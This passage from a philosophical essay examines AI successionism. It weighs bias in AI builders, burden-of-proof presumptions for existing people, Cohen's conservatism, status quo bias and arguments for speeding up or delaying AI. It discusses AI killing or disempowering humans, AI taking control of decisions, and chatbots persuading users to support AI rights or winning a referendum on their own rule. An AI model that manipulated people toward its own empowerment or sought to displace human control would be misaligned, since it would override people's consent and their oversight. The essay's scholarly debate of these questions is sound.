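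If equal debunking succeeds, bare intuitions lose the most weight as evidence. A person can no longer argue from the feeling that humans simply come first, or that a civilisation spread across the stars would be magnificent. The testimony of adherents also loses weight, which is serious because, as Ballantyne observes, most of what we believe comes from other people. Anyone who became a successionist because clever engineers were successionists, or pro-human because everyone they knew was, needs other reasons to hold that view.

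The debunking explanations don't undermine arguments whose premises have other support. The table lists the main arguments of this kind, assuming that the explanations have discredited tribal loyalty and comforting beliefs but not every belief about value.

| Side | Surviving argument | Other support for its premises | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-human | AI successors might feel nothing, and then nobody would be there to enjoy the future | We know that humans have experiences, and have no agreed test for machines | Whether future AIs will be conscious |
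| Pro-human | Powerful AIs might kill or dominate people | A machine can do a human job without sharing human values | How likely this is, and whether engineers can prevent it |
| Pro-human | People have rights to life and self-government | Both camps rely on such rights elsewhere, and Shiller rules out replacing people by force | Whether these rights tell against a gradual and voluntary decline |
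| Pro-human | Many people want humanity to continue, and replacement would frustrate them | An impartial judge who counts desires has to count this one | Whether the gains to others would outweigh it |
| Successionist | Conscious AIs would matter morally | People in both camps think it wrong to torment a creature that can suffer | Whether caring about AIs gives us any reason to make way for them |
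| Successionist | Artificial minds could live better lives than ours on the same resources | Both camps think that pain is bad and happiness good | Whether we should create happier beings in place of our own descendants |
| Successionist | Our biological descendants may come to hold values that we would hate | Human values have changed enormously in the past | Whether people could steer the change |

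Several of the open questions are factual. Engineers and scientists may learn more about whether AIs are conscious or can be made safe, so people who suspend judgment now need not do so forever. If evolution has discredited our beliefs about value as well, the table loses many of its entries. The factual premises would remain, but nobody could say why a world without experience, or a massacre, would be bad.

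### Acting while undecided

Even complete suspension of judgment about value wouldn't settle what to do. Critics of the ancient sceptics argued that someone who suspended judgment about everything could not act, because acting requires belief. Srinivasan takes up an answer that Michael Frede found in Sextus, that a person can still have an impression and be guided by it without claiming that this is how things really are. She thinks philosophers might treat their own theories this way, and says that she doesn't believe many of hers outright. A legislator could vote to keep humans in charge because that seems wiser to her, while admitting that she doesn't know which future would be best. But a colleague with the opposite impression could make the same admission and vote the other way.

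Abstaining also affects the outcome, because if everyone who is unsure about AI successors stands aside, the companies go on building and the people who are sure decide the matter. And even when someone is equally unsure of two views, being wrong about one may be worse than being wrong about the other. Pam and Quentin may have no idea whether a kangaroo is in the kitchen, but they still have to decide whether to send a toddler in for breakfast. If the arguments about AI are evenly balanced, a rule for choosing has to come from somewhere other than the debunking, which only took reasons away.

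People can also act on their doubts before they know whether the doubts are serious enough to change their minds. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) discusses "gray cases", in which learning about the origins of a belief worries someone but doesn't justify giving it up. It argues that the worry is still a practical reason to respond. An engineer who suspects that his view of AI successors is a little too convenient might ask someone outside the industry to look for flaws in it. A pro-human campaigner could write down in advance what evidence about an AI's inner life would change her mind.

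## Does the builders' conflict of interest tilt the balance?

The engineer who asks an outsider to look for flaws in his view has good reason to. If AI successors would be a fine thing, his work matters enormously and he has nothing to feel guilty about. If they would be a disaster, he has spent his career helping to bring one about. A schoolteacher who hopes that humans will go on running the world has no career riding on the answer. Critics of successionism can turn this difference into an argument that the two attitudes don't deserve equal suspicion:

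1. People who build AI gain money, status and a clear conscience if replacing humanity is acceptable.
2. People who stand to gain from a conclusion tend to reach it whether or not it is true.
3. People who oppose replacement stand to gain nothing comparable.
4. So when builders approve of replacement, we should discount their opinion more heavily than we discount their opponents'.

Successionists usually attack the third step, but the first is less obvious than it looks.

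### What the builders stand to gain

There is certainly money around successionism. Vox found staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at Faggella's symposium on a "Worthy Successor". Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) and writes as Beff Jezos, runs a company that aims to build the world's most efficient computers. Its investors include Garry Tan, head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, who put "e/acc" in his social media biography. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #195*).

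But AI builders don't need anyone to accept human extinction to make money. Customers buy AI as a tool, and a company whose staff told customers that they ought to die out would lose business and attract regulators. The successionist premise that AIs matter morally could also cost companies money, since a company that sells the labour of machines does better if the machines have no claims of their own. Companies profit when people believe that AI is useful, that it is safe enough, and that humans will stay in charge. OpenAI's statement that people must remain in control therefore suits its business at least as well as successionism would, and a critic who discounts opinions that suit a company has to discount that one as well.

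A more ordinary kind of reassurance is the belief that AI can always be turned off, which lets an engineer work in peace without thinking about successors. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those who wanted to develop artificial general intelligence soon gave an average of 3.4 to "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 2.76 among all participants. The difference is modest, and it may arise because people who already trust the off switch see less reason to wait.

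Status and conscience fit successionism better than money does. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and that they can do so without losing the majority vote they jointly hold on most matters. Someone who gives away most of a fortune has less money at stake in whether AI turns out well. But they keep their power, and giving may make it easier to feel good about how they earned the money. The pledges aren't evidence of what the founders believe, and Amodei has publicly rejected a handover. But they show that a person can give up the financial interest while keeping the interests in status and conscience.

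Builders with a troubled conscience also don't always adopt a comforting theory. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo 2026) describes an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, who expects AI to leave nearly everyone permanently unemployable. "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI," Lin said, adding, "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." Kulveit's builder's dilemma predicts that someone in this position will want to see himself as a hero. Lin doesn't seem to need to, perhaps because his distance from the people affected comforts him enough.

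### How far an interest can move a conclusion

Nobody has measured how a salary from an AI company affects a person's views on the future of humanity. The closest large body of data comes from medicine, where researchers have compared studies funded by manufacturers with studies that weren't.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by an international network that assesses medical evidence, draws on 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality for the first figure and low quality for the second. According to *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, an earlier version of the review put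 the first figure at 1.24, based on 14 papers covering 1,588 studies, so the estimate has been fairly stable.

Suppose half of all independent studies of a drug favour it. At a ratio of 1.34, about 67% of sponsored studies would favour it. We would see that result if sponsorship determined the conclusion in about a third of the sponsored studies and the evidence determined it in the rest. The effect is large enough to matter to patients, but most sponsored studies would still reach their conclusions because of the evidence.

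The figure could be too low for AI. A drug trial has a control group and measures whether patients recover, but no trial can establish that a world of machines would be as good as ours, so a conflict of interest can more easily bias the conclusion. The figure could also be too high, because a drug company pays for research on its own product and can decline to publish unfavorable results, whereas no AI company is known to have paid anyone to conclude that humans should give way to machines.

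Experiments show that people's judgment can be distorted even by an interest they didn't choose. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of participants the documents from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One person argued for the injured rider and the other for the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Each could also earn a bonus for accurately predicting what a judge would award, and those on the rider's side predicted higher awards. When participants learned their roles before reading the documents, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards.

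Because the roles were assigned at random, the disagreement can't have come from people choosing the side they already believed in. The timing suggests that having a stake biases people mostly while they are taking in the evidence. If that holds for AI, an engineer's opinion about successors should be discounted more if they first considered the question after joining a laboratory than if they had reached the same opinion years earlier as a student. The experiments on meat-eaters support this, since people who had just eaten beef thought less of animals. But all of these studies found shifts of degree, and none led people to adopt a view that nearly everyone around them finds repugnant.

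### No one has counted the successionists

To show that builders' jobs affect their views, a critic would want evidence that builders approve of replacement more often than similar people who work elsewhere. No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers whether they approve of replacement and broken down the answers by employer.

In the best-known survey, from 2023, researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered that version of the question. These estimates don't show whether researchers want AI successors, since someone who longs for them and someone who dreads them could both have answered 5%. A newer survey, reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound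 alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, comes a little closer to measuring that. More than half of the AI researchers questioned want to slow or stop the development of the most capable systems. Successionists who want humans replaced soon would presumably not want that, though more patient ones might, in order to get the successor right.

In the 2025 survey of experts, safety researchers firmly rejected the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, with an average of 1.57 out of 5, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. This is little evidence that engineers play down the danger of their own products, because their average was only 0.3 away from that of academics. Safety researchers stand out more, and their answer also suits their jobs, since few people would fund research into a danger they thought was exaggerated.

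Jobs may also have little effect on opinions, with people instead choosing jobs that match the opinions they already have. The Harvard study shows how strong this sorting can be. Before the event, which was about extinction risk, the audience gave the catastrophe an average probability of 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure. The wording of the question differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

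If laboratories attract successionists without creating them, we should still discount the agreement among their staff, but for a different reason. Ballantyne mentions a juror who knows that a lawyer has searched for experts who support her side. The juror may give their testimony less weight even if they are all honest and unbiased, because the lawyer didn't call the experts who disagreed. Similarly, ten engineers who favour AI successors may show only that such people like working in AI. We should then give their number little weight, but we needn't think that any of them reasoned badly. A study that questioned computer science students before they looked for work, and again five years later, could show whether laboratories attract successionists or create them.

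### Doesn't everyone have a stake?

Successionists can answer the third step of the argument by pointing out that everyone alive has a stake in not being replaced, and that most people care much more about staying alive than about their salary. If self-interest discredits the builders' support for succession, it should discredit other people's opposition to it even more.

A bias that everybody shares is still a bias, so the schoolteacher's interest can't be dismissed because everybody has it. But the builders have it too. At drinks after the symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Sigal Samuel of Vox that it would be fine if no humans survived. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on in AIs because they have learned from human writing, and said he was okay with that "on the cosmic level". His opinion suits his employment but runs against his interest in staying alive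 and, presumably, in his friends staying alive. We normally give people extra credit when they say something strongly against their own interests, so a critic who gives his opinion less weight because of his salary should, to be consistent, also give it more weight because he would die too.

How much credit he deserves depends on whether what he could lose feels real to him. He receives his salary every month, while extinction may seem to lie beyond his lifetime or to happen only to other people. A biologist at the same gathering wanted humans to merge with AI and accepted that only a select group would survive. Samuel suspected that this group would look much like the guests. If people discount distant losses as heavily as they usually do, the salary will tend to influence them more than the risk of extinction, and some of the asymmetry returns. But it returns only because one interest is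 more immediate, and a pro-human person who fears dying in an AI catastrophe within five years also has an immediate interest.

Organisations that warn about AI also have a conflict of interest, because their grants and influence depend on people thinking that AI is dangerous. Critics have accused them of slanting their work. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the 2023 survey of researchers "may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective". The temptation to slant work depends on how much of a person's own living is at stake, so someone whose whole salary comes from a small charity has as much to lose as an engineer at an AI company, even though the sums in the industry are far larger.

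However, the campaigners' financial interest is in the forecast that AI is dangerous. A campaigner who learned that AI was perfectly safe would need a new job, but could still want a human future. And most people who want one have never been paid by an organisation that warns about AI. So the conflict of interest gives us a reason to be wary of professional forecasts of doom, but hardly any reason to be wary of a schoolteacher who wants a human future.

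### Poor judges with a right to object

An interest can bias someone's judgment and also give them a right to be heard. Suppose a company plans to build a smelter upwind of a woman's house. She could lose a lot of money, so she is a poor judge of how poisonous the smoke will be, and no court would let her decide the case. But the same interest gives her what lawyers call standing, so the court has to hear her. A chemist from another country would make a far better expert witness, but he can't bring the case because the smoke wouldn't affect him.

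The smelter's owner also has an interest, and it probably biases him about as much as hers biases her. The two interests are similar as grounds for distrusting someone's testimony, but very different as grounds for a claim. He expects a large gain from a risk that falls on other people, which doesn't give him any say over what she breathes, while she wants only to be spared the risk.

The builders of AI are in the owner's position, and some of them seem to recognise it. Torres quotes Sam Altman imagining how he would feel if he weren't involved: "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" The outsider he imagines is objecting to what somebody is about to do to him, not giving expert testimony about the value of machine minds, so he doesn't have to be impartial.

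This changes how we should read opinion polls. Teslo reports that the firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about the futures Silicon Valley has in mind, and that the respondents did not find those futures desirable. A successionist can fairly object that the respondents had a stake in the matter if we use their answers as evidence about which future would be best. But we can also treat the answers as a record of what the people affected would refuse, and then their stake is the reason for asking them.

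A pro-human person's standing to object to being replaced doesn't show that AI successors would lead worse lives, just as the woman's standing to object to the smoke doesn't show that it is poisonous. Also, not every loss gives someone the right to prevent it. A grocer loses money when a better shop opens across the street, but he can't forbid it. Noblemen once shared a strong interest in keeping political power to themselves, but that didn't give them the right to veto others' demands for a share.

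A control successionist can argue that humans today are like the noblemen, because under AI rule they would lose a privileged position rather than their lives. The comparison works only if AIs, like the commoners, have a claim to a share of power. If they don't, giving them control looks more like abolishing elections than extending the vote. Even if they do, the commoners had a claim only to a share of power, whereas a handover would give AIs all of it. So people have very firm standing to object to being killed, and somewhat less firm standing to object to sharing control with minds that can also be wronged.

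### Successionists with no job in AI

If the conflict of interest explained successionism, we would expect people with the conflict to be successionists and people without it not to be. Some well-known cases don't fit this pattern.

One commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* does not work in AI and claims to be free of its temptations. The commenter argues that if the universe contains easy ways for a civilisation to destroy itself, humans will find them within a few centuries whether or not they build AI. A powerful AI would be much better at surviving than we are, so the commenter concludes that the realistic choice is between a future in which at least the AI survives, perhaps with us under its care, and one in which nothing intelligent remains in the solar system. The argument depends heavily on the premise that humans alone are almost sure to ruin themselves. The commenter doesn't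 establish that premise, but this flaw can't be traced to a financial interest in AI.

The builders' conflict of interest doesn't obviously apply to everyone with successionist views. Hanson is an academic, and Shiller published his case for replacement in 2017, years before anyone got rich from chatbots. Scott Alexander, a blogger, would tell a wise and kind enough superintelligence, "Please arrange the universe as you see fit." Zhou (2026), who admires Alexander, quotes this with dismay in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*. A determined critic could say that all three gain attention from a startling thesis, but so does nearly everyone who publishes one, including the people who wrote against them.

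Some people with the same conflict of interest reach the opposite view. Page and Musk both had a great deal to gain from AI in 2015, yet they quarrelled about this. Musk now owns an AI company, and his post about biological bootloaders sounds closer to Page's view than to his own earlier one, as the interest explanation would predict. But this is a single case, the post is ambiguous, and much else happened in the eleven years between the quarrel and the post. The laboratory employee who told Teslo that AI rule was not his preferred outcome is a clearer exception, because he had a strong interest in preferring it.

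Some builders have spoken against their interests about the dangers of AI. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes". Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, and that some want training to stop. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, Amodei has set out what he thinks AI legislation should contain. Some of this could still be self-interested, since calling a product frighteningly powerful also advertises it, and new rules may burden smaller rivals more, but a resignation is harder to explain that way.

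These exceptions don't refute the claim that the conflict biases people. Smoking causes lung cancer, even though some heavy smokers never get it and some people who never smoked do. The exceptions do rule out the stronger claim that successionism is only the ideology of people who profit from AI. To establish the weaker claim, a critic would need to compare the rate of successionism among builders with the rate among similar people who don't build AI, and nobody has collected those figures.

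### How much to discount

Suppose that working in AI determines a builder's opinion about as often as sponsorship seemed to determine the conclusions of drug studies, roughly one time in three. In the earlier illustration, the builder's approval would still favour successionism by about 1.5 to 1, compared with 2.3 to 1 for someone without that influence. An undecided person who heard from one such builder and one wholly disinterested opponent would then give the pro-human view a probability of about 61%. That figure would be higher, but not enormously so, if the influence were twice as strong. It would be lower if the opponent's interests also influenced their opinion, and few opponents are wholly disinterested.

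The conflict of interest therefore justifies a fairly modest discount on claims that builders ask us to take on trust, but not on claims by Hanson or Shiller.

The builders' conflict of interest is also a reason to discount only their word, not their arguments. One reader of Kulveit's post found its account of the builders' motives convincing but pointed out that it doesn't settle the philosophical question of whether humans are the best long-term stewards of value.

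The drug studies complicate the usual advice to ignore the author and check the argument. Cochrane's reviewers found that, by the standard tests of quality, sponsored studies were no worse than the others, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received the drug. The bias came from something those tests don't measure. One of the reviewers, Lisa Bero of the University of Sydney, and her colleagues thought a sponsor might influence, among other things, how researchers frame the question, which results they report, and how they "spin" their conclusions (Medical Xpress, 2017). A reader who checks one paper at a time can therefore find nothing wrong with any of them and still come away with a false picture.

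Arguments about AI could be skewed in the same way, even if each one is respectable, because the awkward ones are missing. Kulveit complains that writers who promote AI successors often avoid asking who has the right to decide, or what should happen if people don't agree to be replaced. If clever people with time and money spend years describing the joys of digital minds, and nobody funds equal work on those questions, the case for successionism will look stronger than it is. The remedy is to do the missing work, which would be worth doing whatever the builders' motives were.

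Cochrane's review also suggests checking whether an argument's conclusion goes further than its support. In sponsored studies, conclusions matched results only 0.83 times as often as in other studies, so the writers tended to claim more than they had found. Kulveit notices a similar gap in successionist writing, between the claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable and the claim that the forms we are likely to get if we do nothing will be good. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and this objection would be just as strong if the writer had no financial or social stake in succession.

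## Must those who would replace existing people carry the burden of proof?

Under the presumption for existing people, those who would replace people now alive must justify doing so, and they lose if the arguments are even. A family has the same advantage over a developer who wants to pull down their house and build a better one. The developer has to make the case, and the house stays unless that case is stronger than the case for leaving it alone. The family doesn't have to show that theirs is the best possible use of the land.

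Presumptions vary in strength. The accuser carries the burden of proof in both civil and criminal courts, but a civil claim need only be more likely true than not, while a criminal charge must be proved beyond reasonable doubt. Presumptions also vary in whom they protect. A rule against killing people now alive may not protect humans who would be born in 2300, and either group could survive without running the world. The presumption's strength and scope depend on the reason for it, and people have offered at least four reasons.

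### Rights and consent

A patient can refuse an operation without proving the surgeon wrong. Even if the operation might do a great deal of good, the surgeon needs permission because it is the patient's body. If people have similar rights over their lives, and a right to a say in how others govern them, showing that AI successors would be somewhat better is not enough to justify replacing anyone.

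This protects people now alive very well. Kulveit tries to extend it to future generations, writing in an appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that current humans have no moral right to make extinction-level decisions for all potential future humans. But people who never come to exist can't complain that somebody decided for them. If merely possible humans had a claim to exist, merely possible AIs would seem to have one too, and there might be far more of them. Kulveit's better argument is that most humans want their children to inherit the future, which is a wish of people now alive.

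He cites no survey for this. The polls by Blue Rose Research and the Future of Life Institute suggest that Americans haven't agreed to be replaced. But someone who wants a pause until AI is proved safe might welcome a safe successor, and Americans can't answer for everyone else.

Polls are better at showing refusal than consent. A majority against the handover would show that the public hasn't given permission, but even if most people voted to hand over the government of the world, the change would also bind those who hadn't agreed. Requiring everyone's agreement would give each person a permanent veto, and hardly any political change could get past that. So where control is concerned, people's right is probably to take part in a fair decision, even if it goes against them.

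The consent must also be free. As Kulveit notes, chatbots can already persuade users to support AI rights without necessarily making much progress in philosophy, and stronger systems will probably be more persuasive. If an AI won a referendum on its own rule after advising most of the voters, we should be as suspicious as when a dying man leaves everything to the nurse who helped him write his will.

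### Keeping the choice open

Kulveit also argues that humans could become much wiser, individually and together. A wiser humanity could still decide, after reflection, to hand over to AI, but if we hand over now, we may never be able to reverse it.

A simple example shows how much waiting could be worth. Suppose AI rule would turn out either 10 points better than human rule or 10 points worse, with equal chances. Handing over now would gain nothing on average, and neither would ruling it out for ever. If people could first find out which, and hand over only if AI rule were better, they would gain 5 points on average. Even if their finding was right only 80% of the time, they would gain 3 points on average, so waiting would be the best choice unless the delay did more than 3 points of harm.

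A successionist can accept this argument, since it doesn't assume that humans matter more than machines. It protects human control only until there is nothing more worth learning. It also requires that enough people survive to make the choice, but that might be only a few thousand, so it protects individuals much less than their rights do.

Refusing to build successors could be irreversible too, if humans destroy themselves first. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, therefore propose artificial successors as a kind of insurance. If climate change or an incurable virus were already driving humanity to extinction, humanoid robots could carry on some of what was valuable about us. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their article, raises the worry that the effort would be better directed at preventing extinction, but allows that it might be irresponsible to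 have no plan for the worst case. The plan is compatible with the presumption, because successors who arrive when humans are dying out anyway replace no one. However, Lavazza and Vilaça expect such an emergency to leave no time for democratic procedures that everyone accepts, so a decision to use the plan might still lack consent.

Creating conscious machines is also hard to undo, because turning them off might amount to killing them. Anyone who wants to keep humanity's options open therefore has a reason to be cautious about creating such machines, even if humans would control them.

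### Conserving what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a more general presumption, which he describes as a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something of greater value could replace it.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the idea with a story in which Michelangelo has carved his *David* from a unique material and realises that he could destroy it and use the material for an even more beautiful Eve. Cohen would want him to leave *David* alone. Someone who would make the exchange values the statue only for its beauty. Cohen uses "particular value" to mean the value a thing has as the particular thing it is. Personal value comes from a thing's relation to somebody, as when a family keeps its slow, arthritic old dog although a friend has offered them a livelier puppy.

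Cohen applied both ideas to humanity. According to Pugh and colleagues, he thought we have one reason to preserve human beings because of the kind of value they exhibit, and another because "they are us". He would even have kept some of our faults, such as envy.

It is less clear that this covers people who don't exist yet. Pugh and colleagues point out that particular humans exist now, rather than some abstract "humanity". One of Cohen's favourite examples suggests a reply. He wanted All Souls College, Oxford, to keep its character, though not to stay exactly the same. A college survives only by admitting new members, so anyone who wants to conserve it has to care about its future members. If humanity exists in the way a college does, conserving it requires future generations. It may or may not require human control. Some things, such as statues, can be conserved without governing themselves,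 but a self-governing college that started taking orders from a ministry would arguably lose part of its character.

Cohen allowed that a large enough gain could justify replacing something, and thought that justice always took priority over conserving. So if AIs gained a just claim to share power, his principle could not justify refusing them. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, adds that people who judge acts only by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as valuable in itself. A successionist could then count humanity's long history in its favour and still conclude that the benefits of replacing humanity outweigh it.

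Once a replacement has happened, the principle favours the new thing over the old. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines that All Souls College turns into, among other things, a Christian rock label. Cohen's principle would then give us some reason to keep the label, if it has any value of its own, and none to bring back the college. It would likewise protect an AI civilisation once one existed. Nebel prefers a version that protects valuable beings for whom things can be good or bad, out of concern for their good. This version covers everyone now alive and any AI with a welfare of its own, but it is less clear whether it covers a species.

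### Bad for whom?

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. Killing everyone would be terrible for the people killed. But if nobody ever builds Shiller's happy machines, nobody misses out, because there is no one who could have had those lives. On this view, the gains successionists promise therefore can't offset the losses of existing people.

The same reasoning removes any duty to keep humanity going. If the last generation were content to have no children, nobody would be worse off. On this view, human control matters only as far as living people would suffer from losing it. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* also describes a "benign" extinction, in which the species disappears but its members survive by becoming posthuman. A person-affecting view gives us no reason to regret this, provided the survivors are the same people and their lives are good. According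 to the commentary, their lives would probably not be worth much if they weren't conscious, since few of us would choose extra years as a sleepwalker, even one who played superb chess.

Few people accept this view without exceptions. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) say it would be hard to deny that deliberately selecting embryos with severe genetic disorders is a bad idea. Yet a child born from such an embryo would not otherwise have existed. If a miserable life can count against creating someone, it is hard to explain why a happy one can't count in favour.

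| Ground | People now alive | Future human generations | Human control | What would lift the presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights and consent | Protected strongly | Protected only through the wishes of living people | Protected as a right to take part in the decision | Free agreement |
| Keeping the choice open | Protected only as far as someone must survive to choose | Protected while there is more to learn | Protected for the same period | Enough knowledge, or too costly a delay |
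| Cohen's conservatism | Protected | Protected if humanity is an existing thing, as a college is | Protected if self-government is part of what is valuable | A much better replacement, or a claim of justice |
| Person-affecting views | Protected strongly | Not protected | Protected if living people would suffer from losing it | Nobody being left worse off |

### Are we just used to being in charge?

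A debunker can explain the presumption without mentioning tribal instinct, because people tend to favour whatever they already have. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar, chosen at random, for filling in a questionnaire. When the experimenters offered an exchange, about 90% kept what they had. In another study, 60.2% of Californian electricity customers with a reliable service wanted to keep it, and only 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of the customers with the less reliable service, 58.3% wanted to keep it.

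Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the current state of affairs, and they propose the Reversal Test to detect it. Suppose somebody thinks it would be bad to make people more intelligent. If they also think it would be bad to make people less intelligent, they are implying that the current level of human intelligence is better than any level close to it. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so they have to explain it, and if they can't, we have reason to suspect bias. The test therefore puts the burden of proof on the people who want to keep things as they are, which is the opposite of what the presumption does.

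To apply the test here, suppose AI systems make 5% of important decisions today, and a pro-human person objects to raising that share to 100%. If she wants to lower it to zero, she passes the test. If she thinks any change would be bad, she has to explain why 5% is ideal. But she may think that 30% would be best and still reject 100%. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that their test is less decisive for very large changes, because the best level could easily lie somewhere in between. The test is therefore much more useful against someone who resists every small delegation to a machine than against someone who resists a complete handover.

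A successionist might instead vary the intelligence of whoever is in charge, and ask why human intelligence should be exactly right when we wouldn't want chimpanzees running the world. Kulveit can agree that human intelligence isn't exactly right, because he wants humans to become wiser. He objects to a change in *who* decides, and the test is meant for things that vary by degree.

Bostrom and Ord also have a stronger version, the Double Reversal Test. In their example, a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, but a safe gene therapy raises intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison is about to disappear. Nobody would add more poison to stop people from becoming cleverer, so it seems we should have welcomed the therapy even without the poison.

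Suppose an epidemic impairs the judgement of voters and officials, and governments let an AI make the decisions they can no longer make well. Many people would say the AI should step down when the epidemic ends, because they expect emergency powers to end with the emergency, though they might keep it as an adviser. By then AI rule would be the status quo, so status quo bias can't explain why they want it to end.

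The test also doesn't address every ground for the presumption, because it concerns only whether a change would have good consequences. Bostrom and Ord leave open that rights might forbid the change anyway. They accept that risk and person-affecting ethics can sometimes justify keeping things as they are, but argue that neither does so in the case of intelligence. They deny that uncertainty alone is a reason to avoid change. A tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as clever as modern humans could not have foreseen benefits such as poetry or music. This is a good answer to a vague fear of the unknown, but it doesn't defeat the argument for keeping the choice open, which depends on being able to learn more before choosing. Clarke (2016) argues that people can meet the burden in another way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they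 thought.

Cohen's ground is the most exposed, since a preference for existing things over better ones looks very much like the bias itself.

### Left-hand traffic and Job's children

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, agrees that Cohen's principle supports status quo bias but denies that the bias is always irrational. A preference for the status quo is rational if there is a good reason for it, even one that exists only because the thing is already there.

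Sometimes the fact that something already exists gives us no reason to prefer it. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without any cost or confusion. Parliament would seem to have no reason to keep traffic on the left just because people drive there now. But in the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives Job ten more children. Job still has reason to wish he had kept his first children, even if the new ones are just as good. A person who loves someone doesn't want to exchange them for someone slightly better.

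A debunker has to show that the pro-human preference is more like a preference for driving on the left, which is a mere convention. Human lives are clearly valuable in their own right, like Job's children. Human control is a mixed case, because some of our arrangements are mere conventions but others, such as a people's self-government, may be valuable in their own right. Nebel calls this a "partial" rescue, since a reason to preserve something may be weaker than the reasons for changing it.

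Nebel also acknowledges that the article offers no new argument for Cohen's principle. A debunker could claim that our feelings about *David* come from the same bias that made students keep their mugs. That is harder to believe about Job, because we don't think a grieving father is making the students' mistake. Successionists presumably feel the same about their own children.

The presumption could still be tribal if people applied it only to humans. We can test this by swapping the roles. Suppose humans found a planet of peaceful, moderately happy aliens and could replace them with much happier humans. Someone who thinks the aliens would be entitled to refuse is protecting outsiders against her own group, which we would not expect from tribal loyalty. If she thinks humans could simply take the planet, the tribal explanation counts seriously against her presumption. Colonists have often denied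 this protection to people whose land they wanted, so nobody should assume they would pass the test.

### What waiting costs

Matthew Barnett suspects people of bias towards their own species, including when they make the usual case for delaying AI. On his account, that case has two steps. First, an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, so reducing the risk even slightly matters more than reaching a good future a few years sooner. Second, delay reduces the risk from AI. Barnett replies that an asteroid might leave nothing behind, whereas AIs that had killed or disempowered us could go on to build a great civilisation. The argument therefore needs another premise, that their civilisation would be worth much less than ours. Barnett grants that someone could defend this premise, for instance by arguing that AIs won't be conscious. Because he rarely sees anyone do so,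 he concludes that the usual case probably rests on a preference for the human species.

One reader objected that equal value is a strong claim too, so Barnett couldn't just leave the burden of proof with the other side. Barnett answered that the uncertainty is the same in both directions and that we should suspend judgment. But if we do, the value of AI civilisation gives us no reason to hurry or to wait, and the decision has to depend on something else, such as the interests and rights of people now alive.

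Barnett thinks those interests often favour speed. An AI powerful enough to threaten humanity could probably also transform medicine, and many people alive today would die during a long delay. He accepts that delay makes sense for anyone who thinks AI is more likely than not to kill us, but thinks acceleration is the more sensible personal choice for someone who puts the risk below about 15%.

Whether delaying AI benefits someone now alive depends on their age and on how much safer the delay would make AI. Suppose AI will either add 100 years to everyone's life or kill everyone, and the chance of disaster is 20%. A woman of 40 who would otherwise live another 40 years can expect 112 more years on average if companies build it now. If waiting ten years cut the risk to 10%, she could expect about 127, ignoring the small chance that she dies of something else first. A man of 80 with eight years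 left can expect about 86 years if they build it now, and only eight if they wait. The figures are invented, but they show that a presumption in favour of people now alive doesn't support delay for every one of them.

The man's loss is real, and campaigners for a pause ought to count it. But his gamble would also put his neighbours at risk, and like the smelter's owner, he isn't entitled to do that just because he would gain from it.

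Barnett also compares AI succession to the replacement that happens anyway, since every generation dies and leaves the world to people who didn't exist before. The comparison works well for a gradual and voluntary change but badly for a takeover, because new generations don't normally kill older ones to take their place.

### Which views of extinction accept the presumption

In 2025 Émile Torres sorted philosophical views of human extinction into three main groups. Nearly everyone in all three agrees that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will, but they disagree about what else matters.

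On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process of dying out. Killing everyone would therefore be the worst of catastrophes, but there would be nothing to regret if people freely stopped having children. Torres holds a qualified version of this view, which supports a firm presumption in favor of people now alive but none in favor of future generations.

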